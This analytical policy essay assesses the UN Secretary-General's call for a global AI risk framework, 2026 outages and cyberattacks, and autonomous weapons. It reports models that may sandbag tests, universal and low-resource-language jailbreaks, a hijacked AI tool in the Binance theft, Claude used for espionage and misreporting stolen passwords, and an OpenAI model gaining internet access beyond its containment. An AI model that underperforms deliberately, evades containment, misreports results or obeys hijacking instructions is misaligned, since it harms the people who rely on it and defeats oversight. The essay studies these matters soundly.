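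The thresholds differ too. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would count as a systemic risk in Europe, but California and New York only cover models above 10²⁶. Thresholds like these also become outdated as training methods improve, because a developer may be able to train one of the most capable models with too little computation for it to count as a frontier model in California.

Protections vary by date as well as by place. If a Portuguese bank uses the model to decide who gets a loan, the developer's European duties apply now, but the bank's own duties for high-risk uses begin in December 2027. Those duties may be heavier than the bank expects because, as Mills points out, a company that adapts someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties.

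Guterres's word "fragmented" is therefore fair, but it suggests that the protections exist and need fitting together, while the main problem for Barbados is that it has none of its own. Its parliament could pass a law requiring developers to report, within a day, any incident that affects the island. Most developers would probably comply, even for so small a market, because sending a report costs almost nothing, but they would be much less willing to change the model.

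### What the Scientific Panel found

Guterres relied on the Scientific Panel for his claim that safeguards lag behind AI's capabilities. When the United Nations announced the *Preliminary Report*, it warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The Panel's evidence on capabilities is strong. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double twelve times in the seven years between the Commission's proposal of the AI Act and the Act taking full effect.

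Most of the evidence on safeguards is about how to measure what models can do. Models increasingly get almost perfect scores on standard tests, so the tests can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models were trained on the answers. Others can detect a test and might deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability. The usual tests also work poorly for agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks without supervision.

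AI companies run most of the tests on their own models. Governments receive some information by law, but according to the Scientific Panel their experts mainly get the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is normal. Auditors like those the White House accord requires would be better than self-assessment, although the companies would still pay them.

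The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes of ethics. Most operate inside companies, and few measure whether they work in the real world. Some measure only an organisation's inputs, such as money or training courses. The Panel concludes that evidence of their effectiveness "remains thin".

The finding that safeguards lag behind capabilities is weaker than the press release suggests. The Panel has numbers for how fast capabilities have grown but no comparable numbers for safeguards. If most safeguards haven't been tested, nobody can know exactly how far behind they are. A lack of safety evidence would be reason enough to keep a drug or an aeroplane off the market, but it doesn't show that the product is dangerous.

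Some safeguards have clearly improved. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looked for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a given field. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological weapons questions in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

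The Panel describes developers' ability to prevent misuse of models that anyone can download as "almost none", because users can retrain these models and remove their safeguards. A government that wants independence from American companies may choose such a model because the developer can't control how it is used, but that lack of control also makes the model hard to police.

The Panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma": they can act now on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. The Panel took the idea from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio also chaired, so the agreement between the two reports isn't independent confirmation.

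### Countries that cannot check

A rule against unsafe models is of little use to a government that can't tell whether a model is safe. According to Global Issues, Gill cited the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* as finding that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. These teams help contain cyberattacks and restore systems. There are nearly 90 high-income countries and about 25 low-income ones, so the average is between five and six teams per high-income country and about one for every four low-income countries.

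The figure is about computer security in general and doesn't measure the ability to test AI. It is also of little use for judging small countries. The World Bank counts Barbados as high-income, but a rich country of its size may have one team with a few staff.

Rich and poor countries differ much less in AI use than in their number of response teams. From April to June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026). The North's rate is less than twice the South's, while the ratio of response teams is more than 80 to 1. So AI seems to be spreading to poorer countries much faster than the means of dealing with its failures.

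Protections are incomplete in rich countries too. Boechat also cites OECD figures showing that 83% of the organisation's mostly rich member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before officials put a system into use.

Language creates another inequality. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* describes errors in machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One system translated smallpox as syphilis. In another sentence, about the treatment patients had received, "intravenous insecticides" replaced antibiotics.

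A model's safeguards can fail in the same way. The Panel's November 2026 brief found that people can get around them more easily in some languages with little written material online, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN). Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests using mostly examples in English and other widely used languages, and models don't always refuse the same requests in other languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 helped with 79% of them in at least one of the less common languages, compared with less than 1% in English.

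Developers have worked on this since, so the numbers for current models are probably lower. The experiment also shows that weak safety in Zulu affects more than Zulu speakers, because anyone with a translation program could have exploited it.

Testing a model in a local language is fairly cheap. The brief recommends test questions that native speakers help to write. A group of teachers and nurses in Bridgetown could write a few hundred questions in Bajan, including some that a model should refuse, and mark the model's answers. They would learn more about how well the model works in Barbados than from its scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

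Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the Panel also thinks countries without frontier models can use existing systems, adapt open models or build small ones for particular tasks, and can avoid many risks by doing so. Each option requires data, skills and institutions, and the Panel found that investment is currently scarcest in data. This view is more hopeful than the one Guterres gave in Bridgetown, since it leaves small states several choices of their own.

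### The framework

Guterres's remedy is a multilateral AI risk management framework. allAfrica lists six elements:

- a set of safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods for testing AI systems
- agreed standards and safeguards
- a minimum level of openness
- independent bodies to evaluate and oversee the most advanced models
- help for every country in carrying out the other five

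Gill said that countries could use it to build "their own national AI safety infrastructure", and denied that it was a treaty or regulation. Its name resembles that of the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2023. Organisations that follow that voluntary guide take the same steps for any system: they decide who is responsible, work out where the system could do harm, measure the risks and deal with the worst ones first. If the UN version is similar, it would give governments a method for examining models but no rules on which ones to allow.

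Some elements are harder to achieve than others. Governments could agree on common terms and publish test methods without any company's consent. 谭 reports that Guterres wanted evaluations that countries can compare, which would let Barbados use a test result from Norway or Kenya. Independent oversight is much harder, because overseers need access to the model before its release, and only the developer or its home government can grant it. The Panel adds that some of the most promising tests examine a model's internal workings, which customers of a closed model can't see.

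Guterres asked governments both to "begin discussions" and to develop the framework "within the next year". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he proposed starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, which might reconcile the two requests. Past cases give some idea of whether a year is enough. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, then took eleven months to settle the terms. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in about five months in 2023. A short list of principles by November 2027 therefore seems feasible, but a working system of independent tests does not. Guterres will also have left office long before the deadline.

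In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) argued in September that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists. If so, governments could fill in much of the framework from existing work.

Other governments have parallel projects. About a sixth of the UN's members have signed the call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. Macron's Paris Call also includes companies. He proposes making its principles a condition of market access, which would give them more force than anything in Guterres's framework.

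These calls could help the framework by bringing together governments that already agree on the basics. They could also add to the fragmentation, because a developer might sign the least demanding one and cite that signature when asked about the others.

### The American and Chinese positions

The United States opposes global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control. In September 2026 he again rejected new global governance structures. The administration argues that international bureaucracies would slow a technology that benefits everyone and would give power over it to people no American elected. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the Scientific Panel's members, although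 two of the 40 are Americans.

Supporters of the framework can reply that it contains no central authority. Each government would apply it at home, and the White House accord already asks companies for some of the same measures, such as outside auditors. An American official could accept common test methods without giving up any control. This argument holds for most of the six elements, but not for independent oversight of advanced models, since most of those models are American. Either foreign overseers would examine them, which the US government seems unlikely to allow, or the overseers would be American, and Guterres would have trouble calling that multilateral.

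China says it wants the UN to play the main role, and it warns against blocs. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, by which China mainly means the American export controls on chips and the allies that help enforce them. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. If a group of mostly Western governments required companies to accept its principles before selling in its markets, China could see this as another way of keeping Chinese models out.

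Guterres's framework largely meets this objection because every country could take part. The Norwegian, Finnish and French initiatives meet it only if China can join on equal terms. But in a process open to all 193 members, governments that use AI to watch or censor their own citizens would help define what counts as safe, and a vague text would be the easiest for everyone to accept.

Support for the UN also doesn't commit China to letting foreigners inspect its laboratories. But foreigners need that permission less than they do with American companies, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. An institute in Nairobi can test Kimi as thoroughly as it likes, but can test Claude only through the service Anthropic sells.

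### The case for different rules

Some people think it is good for countries to have different rules. The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. If nobody knows how to regulate AI, it may be wise to let Europe, California and China try different methods and see which works. If a worldwide rule turned out to be wrong, every country would be stuck with it until 193 governments agreed to change it. Collingridge, who wanted mistakes to be easy to correct, might have liked this argument.

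Different rules in different countries are also fairer to people who want different things. A country with few doctors might reasonably accept a medical chatbot that Switzerland would reject.

Guterres conceded much of this when he said that no single model suits every country. His framework would standardise the tests and terms but leave the decisions to governments. In that form, it helps governments experiment with different rules, because they can learn from each other only if they measure the results in comparable ways. The Panel found that hardly anyone measures the results.

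Brandeis's argument also assumes that a failed experiment harms only the state that tried it. That is roughly true of a rule about chatbots in schools, but not of a rule about models that help people break into computers, since those people can attack from anywhere. The case for common rules is therefore much stronger for a few dangerous capabilities than for AI in general.

### Whether a voluntary scheme can check power

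Guterres called AI the biggest transfer of power in human history and proposed a non-binding framework to deal with it. Governments would not have to follow the framework, and if the companies are as powerful as he thinks, they could presumably ignore it too.

Voluntary standards sometimes gain legal force. Texas, for example, gives companies a possible defence under its AI law if they follow NIST's guidance. A UN framework could spread in a similar way. A ministry that doesn't know what to demand from a supplier could copy the framework's tests into its contract, and an insurer could ask for the results.

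The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, is a more impressive precedent. Its 40 recommendations have no legal force, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks treat those countries with suspicion. Kida and Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Most governments therefore do what the FATF recommends.

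Barbados was on the grey list from 2020 to 2024 and changed its laws and practices to get off it. The recommendations were effective in Barbados because its banks need access to those in New York and London, and the United States and other rich countries backed the list. An AI framework would instead have to constrain companies in the two most powerful countries. The closest thing to a grey list for AI would be Macron's proposal to close markets to developers that reject common principles. The European market is large enough to make that a serious threat, but the EU has just postponed part of its AI law, partly to protect its competitiveness.

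## Cyberattacks and system failures as evidence

At his Bridgetown press conference in late November 2026, Guterres said that recent outages and cyberattacks had "exposed the vulnerabilities of the digital systems" that people depend on. He also said that AI is "amplifying the threats" and that AI systems are behaving in ways that "even their developers did not always anticipate". Excerpts from the press conference appeared as his *Global Call for Urgent Action* (2026).

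Each claim needs its own evidence. A failed mail server can show that a system was fragile even if AI played no part in the failure. If criminals use a model for a task its developer knew it could do, AI has added to the threat, but the model's ability was not a surprise.

Guterres named no incident in those excerpts, and neither allAfrica nor EconoTimes reports one from his other remarks that day. His listeners probably thought of the failures of the previous two weeks. Microsoft's e-mail failed in more than 70 countries on 12 November. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every flight in the country after a network failure. On 16 November, customers of the American banks Chase and Wells Fargo couldn't access their money. On 17 November, several Apple services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed.

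Some would also have remembered that hackers had stolen about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October and that OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models in September.

### Four kinds of event

Guterres's three sentences cover at least four kinds of event:

- In an ordinary outage, a service fails although nobody attacked it. In October a cable fault cut the power to a Google data centre in London and disrupted banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*.
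- In an attack without AI, people break into a system or disable it by older methods. Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*, mentions hackers who put code for stealing card details on the websites of 178 organisations in November. They may have used AI, but they didn't need it, since thieves robbed British Airways customers in the same way in 2018.
- In an attack involving AI, the attackers either use AI for part of the work or hijack an AI system that belongs to someone else.
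- An AI system acts outside its instructions when it does something that the people responsible for it did not ask for or had forbidden, and no attacker made it do so.

It can take a while to work out whether an outage is an attack or a system failure. In November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, made many well-known sites unavailable. Engineers first suspected an attack, CircleID reports, but the cause was a change to database permissions, which produced a file too big for the software that had to read it. According to Cloudflare, the file was meant for a machine learning system that detects bots, so AI was involved in a sense. It was still an ordinary outage, because the problem was the file's size and not anything the AI had decided.

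Faults cause more failures than attacks do. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites a report by Splunk, which sells monitoring and security software. The report attributes about 30% of downtime events to cybersecurity problems and the rest to faults in networks, applications and infrastructure. Haranas likewise found that bugs, hardware and cooling problems caused most of the year's big cloud outages.

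One exception in his list was a physical attack. In March, at the start of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon had no army to defend them, and its customers had to move their work to its other data centres.

### The Microsoft outage

The largest of the November failures began in July, when Microsoft updated the software on the gateway servers that handle traffic for its Exchange e-mail service. The new version had a defect that could leave many processes stuck waiting for the same locked resource under heavy load. Microsoft's load tests missed this because they used only older, weaker machines, which were less prone to the problem, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The servers then ran without trouble for more than three months.

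When North American traffic was at its daily peak on 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service for maintenance, and traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers about 15 hours earlier. Microsoft (2026) wrote in its incident report that the servers could normally have handled all three together.

When the first servers froze, the network automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones. If 14% of the servers are missing, the others each carry 16% more traffic, and if 80% are missing, the rest carry five times their normal load. Each server that froze made the next more likely to freeze, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. The separation Microsoft had built between regions should have contained the failure, but another fault stopped it from working.

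Users' devices then made recovery harder by repeatedly trying to reconnect. They opened up to 68% more connections than expected, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*. Any server that came back faced a flood of requests and risked freezing again. Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which an outage sustains itself after the original trigger is gone. Traffic only began to recover after nearly 18 hours.

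In November, a fault inside one company cut off service to police departments, schools, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic because so many organisations rent the same service. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks, had said of a shorter Microsoft failure in April that the damage depends on what relies on the broken part, not on where that part is.

An outage at a shared supplier can also leave its customers open to attack. During the Cloudflare failure in 2025, some customers bypassed the company to keep their websites up. Krebs on Security (2025) explained that this may have removed the filter that normally blocked malicious traffic. Microsoft's list of services affected in 2026 includes Defender, its security software.

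Renting from a big supplier may still be sensible. Suppose 100 ministries run their own mail servers, and each server fails one day a year. The failures mostly happen on different days, so the government as a whole keeps working. If all the ministries move to a supplier that fails one day every ten years, each loses a tenth as much working time. But all 100 lose email on the same day, and the government may have planned only for outages at single ministries.

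The outage is strong evidence for Guterres's first claim and no evidence for the other two. It bears only indirectly on the transfer of power. Microsoft gained nothing from the failure and didn't get anyone to do anything, so by Dahl's definition it exercised no power. But customers learned how much they would lose if the service stopped, and that potential loss is the source of a supplier's influence, as Hirschman argued about trade.

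### Whether AI caused the November outages indirectly

US officials denied that the outages were attacks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the country was "not under systemic attack". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outages to companies fixing flaws "on much larger scale" than before, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

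The reasoning is that AI models have found thousands of software flaws in recent months, so companies have to install more fixes (patches) with less time to test them, and a bad patch can bring down a working system. AI would then have caused outages without any attacker using it or any AI system misbehaving. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) cites a newspaper report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing.

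The published causes don't fit this theory very well. Microsoft's July update was a fix for an earlier problem, but the company introduced it over several weeks, so it doesn't sound rushed. A contractor at the FAA had been installing a new router and blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Chase blamed a software bug and Apple a faulty internal update. Either could have involved a hurried patch, though neither company is reported to have said so. The NSA's network is the hardest case to judge because officials gave no cause.

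The outages may also have come together by chance. Downdetector, which collects complaints about failing services, received 6.4 million reports from the United States in the week to 17 November, four times the usual number. Mark Giles, who directs research at Downdetector's parent company, said it looked like "a bit of a coincidence" (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). The site records a large outage, with more than 50,000 American reports about one company in a day, a little more than once a week on average. If such outages struck independently at a rate of 1.2 a week, four or more would occur in about one week in 30, or once or twice a year, so a week with four needs no special explanation.

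Giles added that outages have become rarer since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years. Downdetector can't determine what causes an outage, so its figures can't rule out the patching theory either.

Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter for *The New York Times*, thinks worse is coming. She wrote that AI had helped triple the pace at which new flaws were discovered since last year, and that the average time before attackers exploit a flaw was now minus seven days, which presumably means the attack came a week before the fix. That average can only include flaws that somebody exploited, which are a small share of all flaws. It is also an odd reason to install patches faster, since a patch can't stop an attack that comes before it, and finding flaws earlier would be a better response.

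### The Binance theft

The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft from Binance, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). A Futurism report on Binance's own investigation, published the same month, describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

Ori Segal, a security executive, did not think the Binance hack was proof that AI makes hackers more dangerous. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), he said the new thing was "not that the attacker had AI" but "that the victim did". He pointed out that the AI tool was Binance's own and argued that nothing else in the theft required AI.

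Earlier thefts support him. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, hackers stole about $620 million from Ronin, a network used by players of an online game, reportedly after an engineer there opened a fake job offer. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea for both thefts. The fake interviews at Binance were therefore an old method, and hackers had already stolen large sums without hijacking an AI tool.

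Segal's argument has a gap, because the hackers may have used AI even for steps that don't require it. They could have used a model to prepare for the interviews or to study Binance's staff, and the victim could not have told. His claim about what was new in the theft is safer than any claim that the attackers did not use AI.

The hijacked tool is good evidence that AI can amplify threats, though perhaps not in the way Guterres's listeners imagined. An AI tool that works inside a company needs access to the company's systems, as an employee does. Anyone who manages to give it instructions can use that access. The tool doesn't have to be a frontier model, and a simple assistant with too many permissions might be more dangerous than a highly capable one with very few.

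The shared tests of frontier models that Guterres wants would help if they measured how easily an outsider can misdirect a model. Binance and its regulators would still have to decide how much access the company gives its own tools.

If the FBI is right, the money also went in an unexpected direction, from a company to a state, North Korea. By outside estimates, the $6.3 billion is around a fifth of what the country's economy produces in a year.

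### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed them on 1 October. The pause was its second in about a month. On 18 August it had announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026).

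OpenAI described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone has to notice the problem before giving that order.

A model can get access it shouldn't have in two ways, and OpenAI's precautions address both. People can leave a connection open by mistake, in which case the incident resembles an ordinary outage, or the model can look for a way around its restrictions and find one. The second case would be much more worrying, because closing one connection would not stop the model from looking for another.

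Whichever it was, the containment did not work as the company intended. That supports Guterres's third claim if "systems" means the model and the barriers around it. People could still stop the training, keep it stopped for eleven days and change the set-up before resuming, so the incident is not evidence of a loss of control.

Guterres also asked for more openness about near misses. OpenAI's account is an example, although the company decided what to include. An airline can't choose what to disclose after a near collision, because in most countries independent investigators examine the aircraft's records.

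### Attackers and defenders

The November outages and the Binance theft don't show how much AI helps attackers. Tests of what models can do give better evidence. To use a software flaw, an attacker has to find it and then exploit it, or turn it into a working attack, and a model may be good at one step and mediocre at the other.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

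AI models that are better at exploiting software flaws are most dangerous for organisations that are slow to install patches. When a software company publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. A model that quickly builds a working attack leaves less time to install the fix, which is a problem for a government with one small incident response team. But defenders can also use these models. A company with a list of a thousand possible flaws can start by fixing the ones a model is able to exploit.

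The selected organisations had only a temporary head start. Epoch estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that applied to Mythos, anyone could have downloaded a model with similar abilities by about November. The lag is an average, so the real date could be months earlier or later.

Attackers have already used AI on a large scale. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers got into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. The case supports the claim about amplification better than anything in November 2026 does, because in this case the attackers were the ones using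 AI.

There is also good evidence that AI helps defenders. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

A more ambitious approach is to prove that a program cannot fail in a particular way. Such proofs used to take experts years; the one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it found.

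A proof covers only the properties and conditions it specifies. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they do one thing at a time. Microsoft's servers failed because many processes were competing for the same resource, so that kind of proof wouldn't have caught the defect.

It is hard to tell whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* left the question open. Defenders have to deal with every flaw because attackers need only one. But defenders can search their own code before they release it, when attackers usually can't. Their main difficulty may be getting the fixes installed, because a hospital, for example, can't restart its computers every time a model finds a bug.

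The restricted release of Mythos bears more directly on the transfer of power than any of the outages, because a private company decided which organisations could protect themselves first. A bank in Bridgetown had no legal right to be among them. If good defence comes to depend on the newest models, decisions like this will affect how safe a country's networks are, and most governments will have no say in them.

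### Which claims the incidents support

| Kind of event | Digital systems are vulnerable | AI amplifies the threats | AI surprises its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outage | Strong support | Only if a rushed fix for an AI-found flaw caused it | No support |
| Attack without AI | Strong support | No support | No support |
| Attack involving AI | Strong support | Strong support | Only if the AI did something its developer had not expected |
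| AI acting outside its instructions | Some support, if it gets past its restrictions | Some support, if it can do damage | Strong support |

Guterres was right that the autumn's failures exposed weaknesses in digital systems, but most of those weaknesses would exist without AI. His claim about amplification is also defensible, based mainly on the espionage campaign, the tests of Mythos and the hijacked tool at Binance, though none of these shows how much damage AI has added overall. OpenAI's incident is the best of these examples for the claim about unexpected behaviour, but it happened inside a laboratory, and few people would call it an outage or a cyberattack.

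The FAA's investigation pointed to a router as the cause of the 13 November outage. But Guterres mentioned AI in the sentence right after the outages, so a listener who had missed a flight that day could easily have concluded that AI was to blame.

His proposal for more openness about serious incidents would help clear up this confusion. If companies and agencies had to disclose what caused a failure, and whether AI had found the flaw, written the fix or carried out the attack, governments could test the patching theory instead of relying on anonymous sources. The rule would have to cover banks, airlines and software suppliers as well as AI developers, since an AI company may never learn that its model found the flaw behind a bad patch.

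## Killer robots and the demand for a ban

Guterres objects to autonomous weapons on moral grounds, so his objection doesn't depend on what caused the autumn's outages. In Bridgetown, allAfrica reports, he rejected the idea of a machine killing people and choosing the victims, the place and "the reasons to do so". In July 2023 he had proposed that governments conclude a treaty by 2026. It would ban weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Governments are about to miss that deadline. Two days before he spoke in Barbados, a conference in Geneva ended without an agreement to start negotiating.

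The 2023 proposal is narrower than Guterres's Bridgetown remark. A weapon that selected enemy soldiers by itself and never broke the law of war would be legal under the proposal, subject to rules, but unacceptable by the standard he stated in Bridgetown. People who "support a ban" may mean either the proposal or that broader standard.

### Three definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, it fires when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", such as the shape of a tank or the heat of an engine. The user doesn't choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

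The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group of targets, the weapon is only "semi-autonomous". The directive bans no weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

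The UN definition comes from a group of government experts who met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their December draft, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. Governments kept the option to exclude some types later.

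The definitions differ most on how specific a person's choice has to be. Suppose an officer sets a missile to attack any tank in a certain column. The weapon could be semi-autonomous under the directive, because a person chose the group. It is probably autonomous under the Red Cross definition, because nobody chose the individual tank. The experts were still working on this in their last session, when Nigeria backed the chair's proposal to add the word "specific" to a passage on groups of targets, according to a UN transcript.

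A remotely flown drone is outside all three definitions because its operator decides when to attack. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* makes the same distinction. Software that recommends targets is also outside them if a person then decides whether to attack. Automatic defences, however simple, are usually inside. None of the definitions requires AI, and the UN notes that some autonomous weapons don't use it, according to *Why have UN efforts to regulate ‘killer robots’ stalled?* (2026), an Al Jazeera explainer reposted by Grenada Chronicle.

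### Hard cases

Many warships carry a radar-guided gun, such as the American Phalanx, that can track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself because the crew would have only seconds to react. In that mode it fits the Red Cross and American definitions of an autonomous weapon, although the directive exempts many such defences from senior review if an operator can override them. Few people want to ban it, but it can go wrong. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane towing a practice target, though the crew ejected and survived.

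The definition that Grenada Chronicle attributes to the UN refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". If governments adopted it, it might not cover a gun that could only hit missiles.

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area before it dives onto a target. Israel's Harpy is autonomous because it searches for radar signals and attacks their source on its own. The American Switchblade sends video to a soldier who picks the target, so it isn't autonomous. Other models can work either way, and whether they count as autonomous depends on a setting that nobody outside the unit can see.

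Suppose a pilot selects a tank on a screen, and jamming cuts the radio link when the drone is 500 metres away. The drone keeps following the image of that tank and hits it. A person chose the target, so the drone is closer to an ordinary homing missile. But if the drone loses the tank behind some trees and picks another vehicle, it has selected a target by itself. The same camera and recognition software could do both.

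The last case is an officer who approves targets that software has chosen, spending a few seconds on each. This does not count as an autonomous weapon under any definition, since a person approves every attack. Yet if the officer approves 99 of 100 suggestions, the review changes only one outcome, and by Dahl's measure the officer has hardly any power over who dies. People also tend to trust a machine's suggestions (automation bias). In their draft, the experts ask states to reduce this bias, but only for weapons that already count as autonomous.

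| Case | Red Cross | US directive | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Autonomous | Autonomous, often with lighter review | Autonomous, unless governments exclude it |
| Loitering munition that finds its own target | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Drone that loses its link and hits the target its pilot chose | Probably not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Probably not autonomous |
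| Officer who approves a machine's targets in seconds | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

A ban that strictly followed these definitions could outlaw a gun that protects sailors from missiles but permit a system that helps kill thousands of people with almost no human thought. The Red Cross seems aware of this. Deeb (2026), in *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*, reports that Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric warned the Security Council on 24 November that decision-support software could produce unlawful targeting on a large scale.

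### Dignity

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies is a "moral red line". She said better technology can't fix this. On this view, killing is so serious that a person should make the decision and should see the victim as a person, which a machine comparing a heat signature with a target profile doesn't do.

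But war has rarely given its victims that consideration. An artillery crew that shells a map square 20 kilometres away doesn't know who it is killing, and a soldier may kill out of hatred or boredom. It is hard to explain why someone dies with less dignity when an algorithm aims the weapon.

Defenders of the argument can answer that somebody decided to shell that square at that moment, and others can ask that person why. The owner of a weapon that searches a city for days decided only that people of a certain description should die. The difference seems real, but it is one of degree, and it is smaller if the weapon searches one trench for ten minutes.

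The dignity argument also applies only to weapons that attack people, since a gun that destroys a missile violates nobody's dignity. The Red Cross has made the same distinction since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict well enough, and to restrict the rest. Guterres's phrase about "the reasons" describes more than any weapon in use does, since people still supply the reasons when they write the target profile.

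### Responsibility

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime, nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander couldn't predict what it would do, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

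Existing law puts responsibility on people, however, and Hinds herself said that the commander remains accountable. In the experts' draft, states and individuals stay responsible throughout the weapon's life, because they can't transfer responsibility to a machine. States would have to operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

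Declaring someone responsible is easier than convicting them. A war crimes court usually needs proof that the accused intended to attack civilians or at least knew what would happen. A commander who used a well-tested weapon in good faith had neither that intent nor that knowledge.

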